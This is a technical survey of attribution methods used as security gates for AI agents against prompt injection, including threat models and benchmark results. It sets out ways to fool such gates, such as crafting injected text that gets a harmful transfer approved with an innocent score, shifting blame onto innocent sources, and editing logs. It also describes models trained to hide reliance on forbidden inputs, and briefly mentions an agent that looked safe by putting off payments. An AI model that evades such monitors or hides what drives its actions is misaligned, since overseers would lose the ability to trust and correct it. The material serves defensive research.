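# Attribution Methods as Security Controls: How They Are Manipulated and What They Must Withstand

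## What attribution is and how it came to control actions

In machine learning, attribution is an estimate of how much each part of an input contributed to a model's output. Researchers developed attribution methods to explain models to people, for example by showing which pixels led a classifier to label a photograph as a bird, or which facts about an applicant led a lender's model to refuse a loan. By 2026 several research groups had also used these estimates to control the actions of AI agents. When an agent proposes to send money or delete a file, software estimates which part of the agent's input led to the proposal and stops the action if the result looks suspicious. Such a component is a gate, which allows, blocks or changes an action based on a score or verdict.

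### What an attribution method outputs

An attribution method usually outputs a list of numbers, one for each part of the input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, represents this list as a vector of each feature's signed share of the prediction. Many methods also require the entries to add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, the difference between the model's output on the input $x$ and its output on a reference input $x'$, such as an all-black image. For a language model, the parts of the input are tokens (words or fragments of words) or longer stretches of text, such as a whole email.

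The choice of reference affects attributions a good deal. Sarpong and Commey take a model that multiplies two numbers, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, at the input (1, 1). Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up the model's rate of change along a line from the reference to the input, gives each number a credit of ½ when the reference is (0, 0). When the reference is (1, 0), the credits are 0 and 1. Both answers are valid because they compare the input with different references. Methods also disagree in practice. The survey cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Two competent teams can therefore get different figures for the same event. This is tolerable when the figures only explain the event, but more of a problem when they determine whether an action is allowed.

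### Agents, tool calls and prompt injection

A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools such as an email client or a bank's payment system. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent as working in a loop. The model receives the user's task and a record of everything the agent has done and read so far. It outputs the next step, usually a tool call, which names a function and its arguments. Software runs the function and adds the result to the record, and the loop repeats until the model makes no more calls. Some calls are privileged actions, which have serious or irreversible effects. *CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) counts executing, writing and sending as privileged, but not searching or reading.

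Everything in the record reaches the model as text, and language models have no formal way to tell instructions from data, as Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *AgentDojo*. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by planting instructions in content that the system will read, to make it act against its user's wishes. Much of the literature calls this "indirect" prompt injection, to distinguish it from attacks typed straight into the prompt. Untrusted content is the content that can carry such instructions (tool results, web pages, emails, files). The threat extends to deployed products. A reported flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, cited by He and colleagues, let an emailed injection extract data without a click from the user.

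*Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to pay Alice but does not provide her account number. The agent calls a banking tool, finds the number and proposes a transfer. Suppose the text the agent reads also contains a planted message directing the money to Mallory, the security literature's traditional name for an attacker. The honest and hijacked runs call the same transfer function and differ only in the recipient, so removing the function would stop the attack but also prevent the payment to Alice. Detecting that outside text influenced the payment is not enough either, because it did so in both runs, although only the user had authority, the right to decide who gets the money.

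### Four ways to estimate the cause

Suppose the agent has just proposed the transfer to Mallory. Builders have four broad families of method for estimating what produced that proposal.

Most current language models are transformers, which build their representation of each token from a mix of other tokens, weighted by attention. *AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) averages the attention weight that each context token receives from the tokens of the proposed action, across all the model's layers, and keeps the text around the highest averages. The model already computes these weights as it runs, so the method needs only one pass and little compute. But Sarpong and Commey note that quite different attention patterns can produce nearly the same output, so a heavy weight on the planted message suggests, but does not prove, that the action depends on it.

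A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when some part of the input changes very slightly, so it can miss a feature that has a large effect overall. Sarpong and Commey give the example $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$. Raising $x$ from 0 to 1 lifts the output by 0.993, almost to its ceiling, but the slope at $x = 1$ is only 0.034 because the curve has flattened out. The gradient at that point would make the feature look nearly irrelevant. Averaging the slope along the path from 0 to 1 recovers the full 0.993.

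Removal is the most direct approach: delete part of the input, run the model again and see what changes. The leave-one-out score is the drop in the log-probability of an action when one part of the input goes missing,

$$\log P(\text{action} \mid \text{input}) - \log P(\text{action} \mid \text{input without that part}).$$

Suppose the model gives the Mallory transfer a probability of 0.80 with everything in place, 0.008 without the planted message, and 0.40 without the user's request. The planted message then scores 4.6 and the request 0.7. CausalArmor computes scores like these. AttriGuard, a related method, reruns the agent with the outside text weakened.

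The last family of methods uses a judge, a language model that decides what or who caused an action. In AgentWatcher, the judge reads the passages selected using attention, the user's task, the proposed action and a set of written rules, then answers yes or no with a short reason. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a study of injection detectors, turns the verdict into a score by dividing the probability that the judge's first word is "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". He et al. warn against using the agent itself as the judge, because a hijacked model can produce a convincing justification for the action the attacker wanted.

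### From a heatmap to a gate

For most of their history, attributions were shown as heatmaps, which colour each pixel or word by its score. A person weighs the map against whatever else they know and may well ignore it. A wrong map can therefore cause harm only by influencing that person's judgement.

A gate acts on attribution scores without waiting for a person to review them. In the Mallory transfer, software subtracts the request's leave-one-out score of 0.7 from the planted message's 4.6 and compares the margin, 3.9, with a preset threshold, perhaps zero. The margin is above the threshold, so the transfer does not go out. AgentWatcher can then halt the agent and warn the user, whereas CausalArmor cleans the suspect text and has the agent decide again. Because no person checks the scores first, attribution errors directly affect what the agent does. A false clearance lets a harmful action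 through because the gate did not identify its cause, and false blame attributes a legitimate action to an attack or holds an innocent party responsible. An attacker also has a new reason to manipulate the scores, since lowering one may be enough to get the transfer approved.

Attribution is useful here, He and colleagues argue, because earlier defences mostly examine what text looks like, and wording is easy to change. In their example, an injection written as a routine office procedure got past a detector called PromptArmor. A successful injection has to cause the action however it is phrased, so they expect a test for the cause to hold up better against new wordings. The argument is sensible, but it depends entirely on estimating the cause correctly.

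### Faithfulness and attribution robustness

Faithfulness is how well an attribution matches what the model's output really depended on. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to people. The distinction already has legal force in the US, where creditors who refuse a loan must send a notice stating the actual principal reasons (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*).

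Nobody can observe directly what a large model depended on, so researchers rely on proxies, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls the validation of faithfulness an open problem. One proxy is infidelity, from Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*. It perturbs the input in many ways, uses the attribution to predict how much the output should change each time, and averages the squared error:

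$$\mathrm{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\left[\left(I^{\top}\phi - (f(x) - f(x - I))\right)^2\right],$$

where $\phi$ is the attribution and $I$ the perturbation. Two simpler tests work on the parts that an explanation singles out. Sufficiency keeps only those parts and checks that the output survives; comprehensiveness deletes them and checks that it does not. Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of these three measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

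An explanation can pass one test of faithfulness and fail another. Suppose two emails both give Alice's account number, and an explanation of the payment names only the first. With the second email removed, the agent still pays Alice, so the explanation passes the sufficiency test. With only the first removed, the agent pays her anyway, using the second, so the explanation fails the comprehensiveness test. A requirement that a gate's attribution be "faithful" therefore means little unless it specifies the test.

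Attribution robustness is how little an attribution changes under small or hostile changes that leave the model's behaviour the same. Yeh and colleagues use a closely related measure called max-sensitivity, which is the largest change in the attribution when the input moves by no more than a set distance.

A method can be robust without being faithful. Suppose a method always assigns all the credit to the user's request. Rewording the planted message never changes its answer, so its max-sensitivity is zero, but it approves the transfer to Mallory every time. Real methods can also come close to ignoring the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer, which destroys what a model has learned. The heatmaps from a popular method called Guided Backpropagation did not change.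 They resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines without a trained model, and still looked reasonable to the eye.

An attribution can also be faithful without being robust. Suppose that in one run the user types Alice's account number into the request, and in another the banking tool returns the same number. The agent makes the same payment to Alice both times, but a faithful attribution has to move the credit for the number from the request to the tool, so it is not robust to the change. Yeh and colleagues note that some sensitivity may come from the model, and that suppressing it could reduce fidelity. But both properties can improve together. On images of handwritten digits, averaging gradients over slightly noisy copies of the input cut their max-sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and their infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84.

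### How researchers score a defence

Many of the results on agents come from AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024. It simulates an office workspace, a Slack team, a travel agency and a bank, and pairs ordinary user tasks with attacker goals. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that the attacker's text is placed where a third party's text would naturally appear, such as in the body of an email. After each run, ordinary code checks the simulated environment to see whether the attack succeeded, for example whether money was transferred. The benchmark doesn't use a language model for grading because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the grader. The first version had 97 user tasks and 629 attack cases. *SecOPD* (2026) counts 949 cases in version 1.2.1, of which 560 are in the workspace and only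 144 in the bank, so an overall average reflects performance on office tasks more than on payments.

The benchmark measures attack success rate, the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal, and utility, the share of legitimate tasks that the system still completes. Either figure alone can mislead. For example, a gate that blocks everything has an attack success rate of zero. *AutoDojo* (2026), which generates new attacks for AgentDojo's tasks, tested the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro. With no defence, AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded less than 10% of the time. PIGuard, a trained detector, reduced that to 0.0% but cut utility from 89.5% to 54.4%, and AutoDojo's own attacks still succeeded 8.2% of the time. An agent can also look safe by not acting. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 under its default prompt had an attack success rate of zero, but according to the run records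 it often put off payments whose details were incomplete.

Such incomplete requests are the most dangerous. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, AutoDojo's attacks against an undefended Gemini-2.5-Flash succeeded 13.9% of the time when the user had specified everything and 66.7% when the user had left the action itself open. A request to pay Alice that omits her account number falls between these two cases.

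AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the common measure for the score underneath a gate. It equals the chance that a random attack scores as more suspicious than a random harmless input, so 1.0 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than chance. In *BASIS* (2026), whose tasks included summarising text and classifying its sentiment, two attention-based detectors reached 1.000 and known-answer detection got 0.500 on the model Qwen3-8B. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) tested one of the two detectors, Attention Tracker, on agent benchmarks because that detector's original tests had used only single pieces of flat text.

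AUROC also depends on what counts as an attack. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) ran 2,000 injections against each of two models and reports separate figures for those that succeeded (800 on Qwen, 569 on Gemma) and those that failed. The successful ones matter most for a gate built on attribution, because an injection that the agent ignored had no effect on its actions and should receive a low score if the scoring is faithful.

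AUROC averages a detector's performance over every possible threshold, but a gate uses only one. *Passing the Test You Trained On* compared detectors at the threshold where each wrongly flags 1% of harmless inputs. A judge built on Qwen2.5-7B, with an AUROC of 0.90, caught 57.4% of attacks. ProtectAI v2, with a slightly lower AUROC of 0.82, caught only 0.5%. At its default threshold, ProtectAI v2 caught 58.6% of attacks but also flagged one in five harmless inputs.

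## Stating what the control protects and who can attack it

A threat model states what a control protects, what an attacker can change and know, and what the attacker wants. Builders of a gate should write one before they choose an attribution method. A score that resists an attacker who can only email the agent may be easy to fake for one who can edit the agent's database. Likewise, a published attack success rate describes a defence against one particular attacker.

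### What the gate protects

Ahad and colleagues' terms describe what the payment agent's gate protects more precisely than "the gate stops malicious transfers" does. The protected action is the privileged action that the user authorised, the protected effect is the result that action should have, and the protected value is a detail the action needs, such as Alice's account number. The user's request determines the action and the effect, and a tool may supply only the value.

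The threat model needs a separate entry for an attack's effect because the agent keeps running after the gate blocks a call. AttriGuard returns an empty result with a warning, and Ahad and colleagues found that the agent may then either complete the authorised action or fail to complete it. Counting blocked attacks would treat those two runs as equal. The threat model should therefore name two losses, money reaching someone the user did not choose and the intended payee going unpaid.

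### What the attacker can change

In *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"), Noppel and Wressnegger sort attacks on explanation methods by whether the attacker manipulates the input, the model or the whole system. Their scheme is about classifiers, but it applies to agents with small changes.

An attacker manipulates an agent's input by writing untrusted content that the agent reads. Attackers on image classifiers usually have to keep their changes too small to see, but that limit mostly doesn't apply to an email from a stranger, because there is no clean original to compare it with. Another limit in the scheme, that the attacker controls only part of the input, fits agents better. The attacker can write anything in an email but cannot change the user's request.

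Some attackers control more than that. Kim and colleagues also tested CausalArmor on DoomArena, a benchmark in which the attacker is a language model that reads the conversation and can overwrite or delete database records. It can delete records the agent needs, so that the agent can't complete the user's task without the planted text. Against the payment agent, such an attacker would replace Alice's real account number with a false one.

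An attacker can manipulate the model by changing its weights or replacing it. The altered model still has to pass acceptance tests, so Noppel and Wressnegger require that its accuracy stay close to the original's or that the two models agree on nearly every input. A model can meet either condition and still produce wrong explanations. In work they cite, one altered model swapped the explanations of two classes, and another inverted its explanation whenever a hidden trigger appeared in the input. Noppel and Wressnegger leave open how far an attacker could get by poisoning the training data alone. A gate also has more models to protect than a classifier does. CausalArmor uses one model as the agent, a smaller one to compute the scores and another to clean flagged text. Tampering with the scoring model would not change the agent's behaviour, so tests of the agent would not reveal it.

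In system manipulation, the attacker controls the attribution tool. Noppel and Wressnegger's main example is fairwashing, in which the operator of a biased model trains several unbiased substitutes and reports the explanation from whichever one best matches the real decision. The biased model still makes every prediction. The operator is the attacker here, and the same could happen with a gate. A vendor whose tool caused a loss has a reason to report scores that attribute the loss to someone else's tool.

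Their scheme has no separate category for someone who edits the record after the event, though system manipulation comes closest. Suppose somebody deletes the planted message from the log of the Mallory run before investigators rerun the leave-one-out test. The investigators then start from a probability of 0.008 instead of 0.80, and their scores can assign influence only to innocent texts. The low starting probability should worry them, because it means the stored input does not explain what the agent did. But if the editor had moved the planted sentence into a supplier's email, the probability could have stayed high and the investigators would have blamed the supplier.

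Defences edit records as well. After CausalArmor flags a text, it replaces the agent's later reasoning with a placeholder, which Kim and colleagues admit may make debugging harder. Investigators need a copy of the run saved before the defence edits it, kept where neither the agent nor an attacker can write to it.

### What the attacker wants

Noppel and Wressnegger also sort attacks by what they do to the prediction and the explanation. An explanation-preserving attack changes the prediction but keeps the explanation looking normal. A prediction-preserving attack changes the explanation but keeps the prediction the same, and a dual attack changes both.

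False clearance is usually explanation-preserving. The agent pays Mallory, and the scores look like those of an ordinary payment.

False blame leaves the agent's prediction unchanged. For example, the agent proposes the right payment to Alice, but text an attacker added to an invoice makes the invoice look like the dominant cause, so the gate intervenes. How much the attacker gains depends on what the gate does next. Halting the agent blocks the payment, whereas CausalArmor's cleaning may only delay it. Kim and colleagues note that if the system flags many steps, its overhead approaches that of cleaning everything.

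Ahad and colleagues found that AttriGuard blocked 47.1% of authorised actions in a set of matched test cases, even though no attacker was trying to cause blocks. They built those cases to probe a suspected weakness, so the figure doesn't estimate the block rate in everyday traffic. But it suggests that an attacker who wanted to stop payments might be able to do so with little effort.

Moving the blame onto a chosen innocent source requires more control over the attribution. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Defense Against Explanation Manipulation*, write the attack on an explanation alone as

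$$\max_{x'} \; d(\phi(x'), \phi(x)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\| \le \epsilon_1, \;\; \|f(x') - f(x)\| \le \epsilon_2,$$

where $x'$ is the altered input, $\phi$ the attribution, $f$ the model's output and $d$ the attacker's objective. The first constraint keeps the change to the input small, and the second keeps the prediction nearly fixed. They use two versions of $d$. One raises the share of attribution on features the attacker wants to highlight, which in their image tests was a randomly placed patch of five by five pixels. The other lowers the share on the features that mattered most originally, in their case the top 50 pixels. With an agent, the first would frame a supplier's email and the second would hide the planted message. Framing the supplier has a practical benefit for the attacker, because CausalArmor cleans only the texts it flags. If it flags the wrong one, the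 planted message stays in the agent's context.

### Getting the action and the score together

An attacker seeking false clearance cannot keep the prediction fixed, since the whole aim is to change what the agent does. The planted text has to produce the harmful action and an innocent score together. As a single objective, the attacker looks for the text $u$ that minimises

$$L_{\text{action}}(u) + \lambda\, L_{\text{attribution}}(u).$$

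The action loss is small when the agent is likely to take the harmful action. It could be a quantity such as the negative log of that action's probability. The attribution loss is the amount by which the suspicion score exceeds the gate's threshold, and it is zero below the threshold. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the attacker cares about the score. This objective is adapted from the one that *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) used to attack image classifiers. The second term in that paper measures the distance from an entire target heatmap. A threshold gate is easier to satisfy because any score below the threshold passes.

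The two terms conflict when the score measures what makes the action likely. One example is the leave-one-out score of the planted message alone, $\log p - \log p_{-m}$, where $p$ is the probability of the transfer and $p_{-m}$ is its probability without the message. If $p_{-m}$ does not change, anything that makes the transfer more likely raises the score and lowers the action loss by the same amount.

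CausalArmor instead compares the message's score with that of the user's request. Writing $p_{-r}$ for the probability without the request, and leaving out CausalArmor's adjustment for the length of the action, the margin is

$$(\log p - \log p_{-m}) - (\log p - \log p_{-r}) = \log \frac{p_{-r}}{p_{-m}}.$$

The probability of the transfer cancels out. For the Mallory transfer, the ratio is 0.40/0.008, or 50, and its log is 3.9, as before. In effect, the gate tests whether the action is more likely without the request than without the message. That is normally the case when the attacker wants something unrelated to the user's task, and the conflict remains.

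The conflict can disappear when the attack builds on the user's request. Suppose the user asks for a payment to Alice, and the planted message changes only the recipient. Without the request, the agent has little reason to pay anybody. If removing the request cut the probability of the transfer to 0.004, the margin would be log 0.5, or about −0.7, and a gate with its threshold at zero would approve the payment to Mallory. These figures are invented. He and colleagues draw the same distinction between control-flow attacks, which need tools that the user's task does not, and data-flow attacks, which change only the arguments of calls the task already requires. They consider data-flow attacks harder to stop because restricting the agent's tools does not help. The templates in Kim and colleagues' AgentDojo tests present the attacker's goal as an extra step, so CausalArmor's near-zero attack success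 rate there is better evidence that it stops added tasks than that it stops altered arguments.

Spreading the influence over several texts could also ease the conflict, because removing any one text would then change little. Kim and colleagues agree that this is possible in theory but expect it to be difficult, since the influence of instructions in ordinary language tends to be concentrated in one place.

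For Integrated Gradients, Zhang and colleagues prove that in a two-class model, with the original image as the reference, the rise in the wrong class's probability cannot exceed the total size of the attributions for the change. Raising that probability from 0.1 to 0.9 therefore requires attributions totaling at least 0.8 in size. Zhang and colleagues point out that a detector not sensitive enough to flag a shift of that size would still miss the attack.

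When an attribution method ignores the model, changing a prediction does not conflict with preserving the heatmap. Guided Backpropagation comes close to ignoring the model, so an attacker could expect to change a prediction without changing the method's heatmaps much.

### An early test on image classifiers

In a 2020 USENIX Security Symposium paper, Zhang and colleagues tested how hard the second goal is to achieve in practice. They took two classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and for each chose 1,000 images that it classified correctly. The attack had to make the classifier assign each image to a randomly chosen wrong class while keeping the heatmap close to the original. The attacker had full access to both the classifier and the attribution method, but could alter each pixel only slightly.

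The joint attack on the classifier and its heatmap targeted four attribution methods: a plain gradient map, a map built from the classifier's last convolutional layer, a search for the parts of the image that lower the prediction when replaced with noise, and a separate network trained to draw the map directly. It fooled the classifiers 96% to 100% of the time. An ordinary attack that ignored the heatmap succeeded 100% of the time, so manipulating the heatmap as well lowered the success rate by at most four percentage points.

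The heatmaps were also convincing. Zhang and colleagues measured the overlap between the highlighted areas before and after the attack, where 1 means identical. For the noise-based search, the overlap was 0.65 under the joint attack and 0.21 under the ordinary one, and for the trained network it was 0.93 and 0.29. The gradient map was the hardest to attack, which fits the idea of a conflict, since the attack used the same gradients to change the prediction.

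In another experiment the attacker also chose the explanation, such as a highlighted rectangle at a random place in the image. This is the image equivalent of shifting blame onto a chosen source. The classifiers still failed at least 99% of the time. For the convolutional-layer method, the heatmap differed on average by 0.04 from the attacker's target and by 0.50 from the original, on a scale from 0 to 1.

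An added detector compared the classifier's answers before and after smoothing the image. It initially caught about 99% of the joint attacks on the noise-based search and the trained network. After the researchers added a term for evading the detector to the attacker's objective, it caught 16.5% of the attacks on the search and 3.4% of those on the network.

Using a second attribution method as a check looked more promising. Images made to fool the trained network shifted its heatmap by only 0.01, but they shifted the noise-based search's heatmap by 0.20, close to the 0.28 caused by an ordinary attack. A defender could therefore compare two methods that work differently. However, an attacker who knew about both could add another term to the objective, which Zhang and colleagues left for later work.

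These success rates should not be applied to agents, because an attacker can change a pixel slightly and follow the gradient, while text changes a whole token at a time, and few attackers have the weights of a commercial model. The setup Zhang and colleagues used also had no gate that acted on the heatmaps. Their results are still evidence against assuming that a second condition makes an attack much harder. When an attribution only loosely follows the model, the attacker can often satisfy both conditions.

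Attackers' different goals also complicate the demand for robust attributions. In the tutorial *Robust Explainability* (2021), Nielsen, Dera and colleagues call for attributions that are robust but also change markedly when an attack alters the decision. Noppel and Wressnegger show why a defender needs both properties. Enforcing stability alone helps an attacker who wants to preserve the explanation, while demanding a large change whenever the prediction flips helps one who wants the explanation to be as different as possible. For the payment agent, the scores should stay the same when an invoice is reworded but the payment is unchanged. If the recipient changes, they should shift towards the text that caused the change.

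### A threat model for the payment agent

In He and colleagues' threat model for AttriGuard, the attacker can put any text into tool results, at one step or several, but cannot change the user's request, the model's weights or the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions). The defender can intercept the agent's steps and run the model again, but cannot see the model's attention or other internal states. This lack of access rules out two families of attribution method for anyone who rents a model through an API.

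He et al. consider two classes of attacker. The realistic attacker knows nothing about the agent, the defence or the user's task and sees none of the run, so he writes text meant to work on many systems. The adaptive attacker knows all of these, watches what the defence blocks and revises the text over many attempts. He et al. think such an attacker is unlikely in practice and include it as a stress test. In that test, the attack success rate against AttriGuard rose from zero to single-digit percentages. Many real attackers would fall between the two. For example, a dishonest supplier may know roughly what the user will ask for, and can learn from each attempt by checking whether the money arrived.

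The threat model also excludes two cases. The first is any attack that works through text alone, without a tool call. The second is full delegation to untrusted content, where the user explicitly lets content an attacker can edit determine the action or a critical argument. For example, if the user says "complete the to-do list in this file", anyone who can edit the file can add an item without an injection. He et al. removed 4 of 96 user tasks and 62 of 944 attack cases from AgentDojo on these grounds, so AttriGuard's results on that benchmark do not cover them.

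Attacks remain in scope when the user lets outside content determine only part of what the agent does. In their example, the user asks the agent to email Alice if a webpage is in English and Bob if it is not. The page's language may determine which of the two gets the email, but getting the agent to email Carol still counts as an attack.

For the payment agent, the completed threat model might read as follows.

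| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What must the gate protect? | The person the user named receives the amount the user chose. |
| What can the attacker change? | Emails, invoices, web pages and other outside text, at any step. |
| What must other controls keep out of reach? | The user's request, system prompt, model weights, scoring software and stored records. |
| What does the attacker know? | Realistic: nothing about this agent, defence or task. Adaptive: all of it, with feedback after each attempt. |
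| What counts as a successful attack? | Mallory gets the money, the gate stops Alice's payment, or an innocent supplier takes the blame. |
| What is out of scope? | False statements to the user without a tool call, and payments the user has fully delegated to editable content. |
| What must the builder still decide? | Who is responsible for a false account number stored under Alice's name. |

The last entry matters because AttriGuard would probably approve that payment. Its rerun weakens the instructions in outside text but preserves the facts, so both runs would use the same false account number and propose the same transfer. It is also unclear whether He and colleagues' exclusion applies, because a user who says "pay Alice" has not explicitly agreed to pay whatever account the record lists. The builder can treat the account records as trusted and restrict who may edit them, or treat them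 as untrusted and have the user confirm any new account before any money is sent.

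## Using attention weights as the signal

The payment agent's gate could read the model's attention weights to check whether a transfer drew mainly on the user's request or on a stranger's email. Researchers have disagreed since 2019 about how much attention weights reveal about the cause of a model's output.

### What an attention weight is and what it costs to read

A transformer is a stack of layers, and each layer contains several attention heads that work side by side. Within a head, every token has a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. The head compares the current token's query $q$ with the key $k_i$ of each token it can see and converts the results into weights:

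$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(q^{\top}k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_j \exp(q^{\top}k_j/\sqrt{d})},$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in each key. The weights are positive and add up to 1. The head's output is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight.

A token's contribution to the attention output depends on both its weight and the size of its value vector. In a hypothetical example, a token with a weight of 0.05 and a value vector of size 20 adds a vector of size 1 to the output. A token with a weight of 0.5 and a value vector of size 1 adds half as much, though its weight is ten times larger.

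The vectors also change from layer to layer. After the first layer, each position holds a mixture of information from earlier tokens. When the model puts a high weight on the word "invoice" in layer 20, it might retrieve an account number that a lower layer copied to that position from another email.

Reading attention weights takes little computation, even in large numbers. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) traces a model's reasoning back to regions of an image. From a model with 32 layers of 36 heads, it gets 1,152 average weights for each region with almost no extra computation.

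Memory is a bigger problem. Fast implementations of attention avoid storing each head's full table of weights, which has one entry for every pair of tokens. Amelia Kawasaki and Stefan Lee, in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, found that keeping the tables raised peak memory from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes at only 2,048 tokens. Doubling the input quadruples the size of each table, and agents' records get long. The method they tested uses only the last token's row of each table, so better software could avoid most of the extra memory use.

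### The debate over attention as explanation

The best-known experiments date from 2019, and most used small models of a kind that large language models have since replaced. In these models, a recurrent network processed the text word by word in both directions, and a single attention layer combined the results into a prediction.

Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention explains a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of which words matter, and moving the weights to different words should change the prediction. They tested both ideas on text classification, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

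For the first test, they ranked the words in each text by attention, by gradient and by the effect of leaving each word out. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and around 0 when they are unrelated. The average τ between attention and gradients ranged from −0.02 on one question-answering task to 0.49 on some of the tweets about drug side effects. On film reviews, attention had an average τ of about 0.44 with gradients and about 0.34 with leave-one-out. They then replaced the recurrent network with a layer that processes each word separately, so each position held information about only one word. Attention matched the other measures much better with this layer, and τ with gradients rose to between 0.50 and 0.79.

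For the second test, Jain and Wallace shuffled the attention weights among the words and kept the rest of the trained model unchanged. In one negative film review, the median change in the predicted score was only 0.006. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals without changing the prediction. In the same review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the new ones highlighted "was", yet the predicted score stayed at 0.01. A reader shown the second heatmap would have drawn a very different conclusion.

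Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used an easier test, which asked only whether the weights rank the inputs to the attention layer by importance and ignored the model's earlier processing. On four collections of reviews and questions, they set one weight to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and checked whether the predicted category changed. Erasing the highest weight usually had more effect than erasing a random one. But in 84% to 90% of cases, depending on the collection, neither erasure changed the category. One likely reason is repetition, since any of several sentences may be enough to show that a question is about sport. Similarly, when two emails both give Alice's account number, erasing the weight on one may not change what the payment agent does.

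Serrano and Smith then erased attention weights from highest to lowest until the model's predicted category changed. Ranking the weights by gradient instead often changed the category with fewer erasures. For every model that mixed information between words before the attention layer, the gradient ranking needed fewer erasures in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking did. In models without that mixing, the attention ranking did about as well as the gradient ranking or better. This suggests that attention weights may be a poor signal in transformers, which mix information between tokens in every layer.

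### The reply, and what it leaves standing

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the swapped weights. A model learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, so replacing only the attention weights produces a combination that was never trained. Alternative weights are also too easy to find, because the model reduces a film review, which averages 179 tokens in the data, to a single number, and many sets of weights will give the same result. They also argued that an explanation can be informative without being the only possible one.

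They first tested whether the models needed attention at all by forcing all the weights to be equal and measuring F1, an accuracy score with a maximum of 1. On one set of news articles, F1 barely fell, from 0.964 to 0.960, so the weights there could hardly explain much. On hospital records of possible diabetes, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They also retrained the same model from eight random starting points. The weights for diabetes-free records varied a good deal between runs, so some of the variation that looks like manipulation may be ordinary noise.

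Next they trained complete models to copy the original's predictions while making their attention weights as different from the original's as possible. This worked, though the weights moved less than in Jain and Wallace's search. On film reviews, one copy reached an F1 of 0.906 against the original's 0.902, and its weights diverged from the original's by 0.405 out of a possible 0.693. So two working models can make nearly the same predictions with quite different heatmaps.

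Wiegreffe and Pinter's best evidence in favour of attention came from reusing the weights in a much simpler model that processed each word without its neighbours. On the diabetes records, the simple model scored 0.753 with the original model's weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself, 0.503 with weights from a copy trained to differ, and 0.404 with equal weights. The original weights evidently contained information about which words were useful for the task.

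That result supports using attention as a statistical clue, but a gate needs stronger evidence because it must determine whether a specific transfer depended on a specific email. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves cautioned anyone hoping to find the "one true, faithful interpretation" in attention.

Attribution methods often disagree, as *Order in the Court* (2021) also found, so a low correlation between attention weights and gradients doesn't show which of the two is wrong. A long tail of unimportant words can also lower τ. *Sparse attention is consistent with feature importance* (Neely and Schouten, 2020) repeated the first test with a form of attention that sets many weights to exactly zero, and compared only the words with nonzero weights. With the older way of computing attention, τ rose to between 0.72 and 0.91. With the scaled dot product, which transformers use, it ranged from about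 0.01 to 0.65. The improvement was large but depended on how attention was computed, and there was none in some tests of the scaled dot product, which matters most here.

### Training a model to hide what it uses

The strongest result against attention as a security control came from Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*. They chose words that a model was not supposed to use, such as "he" and "Ms.", and added a penalty to its training objective:

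$$R = -\lambda \log\left(1 - \sum_{i \in \mathcal{I}} \alpha_i\right),$$

where $\mathcal{I}$ is the set of forbidden words and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when those words get no attention and grows without limit as their share approaches 1. It says nothing about whether the prediction may depend on them.

In one task, the model had to distinguish surgeons from other physicians using short biographies. The researchers had skewed the data so that gender was a useful clue. They tested BERT, an early transformer with 12 layers of 12 heads, and blocked the gender words from passing information to other words. With ordinary training, attention on the gender words averaged 13.9% and accuracy was 97.2%. The penalty on attention to those words cut it to less than 0.001% without changing accuracy. Accuracy fell to 95.0% when the gender words were removed, so the manipulated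 model must still have been using them. Checking each head separately would not have helped, because a variant of the penalty reduced the highest share of attention that any head gave to gender words from 99.7% to less than 0.001%.

The models got around the penalty in different ways. The simplest model enlarged the vectors of the forbidden words, so that a tiny attention weight still carried a strong signal. The recurrent network moved the information to neighbouring words before the attention layer. When the researchers set its attention on pronouns to zero, it still identified the gender of more than 99% of the people described. Only some of the smaller models could not hide their reliance on the forbidden words without losing accuracy. On a sentiment task, the recurrent network's accuracy fell from 76.9% to 61.0%, while BERT's stayed above 90%. Pruthi and colleagues suspected that spare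 capacity made the difference. If so, large language models would have more than enough to hide their reliance too.

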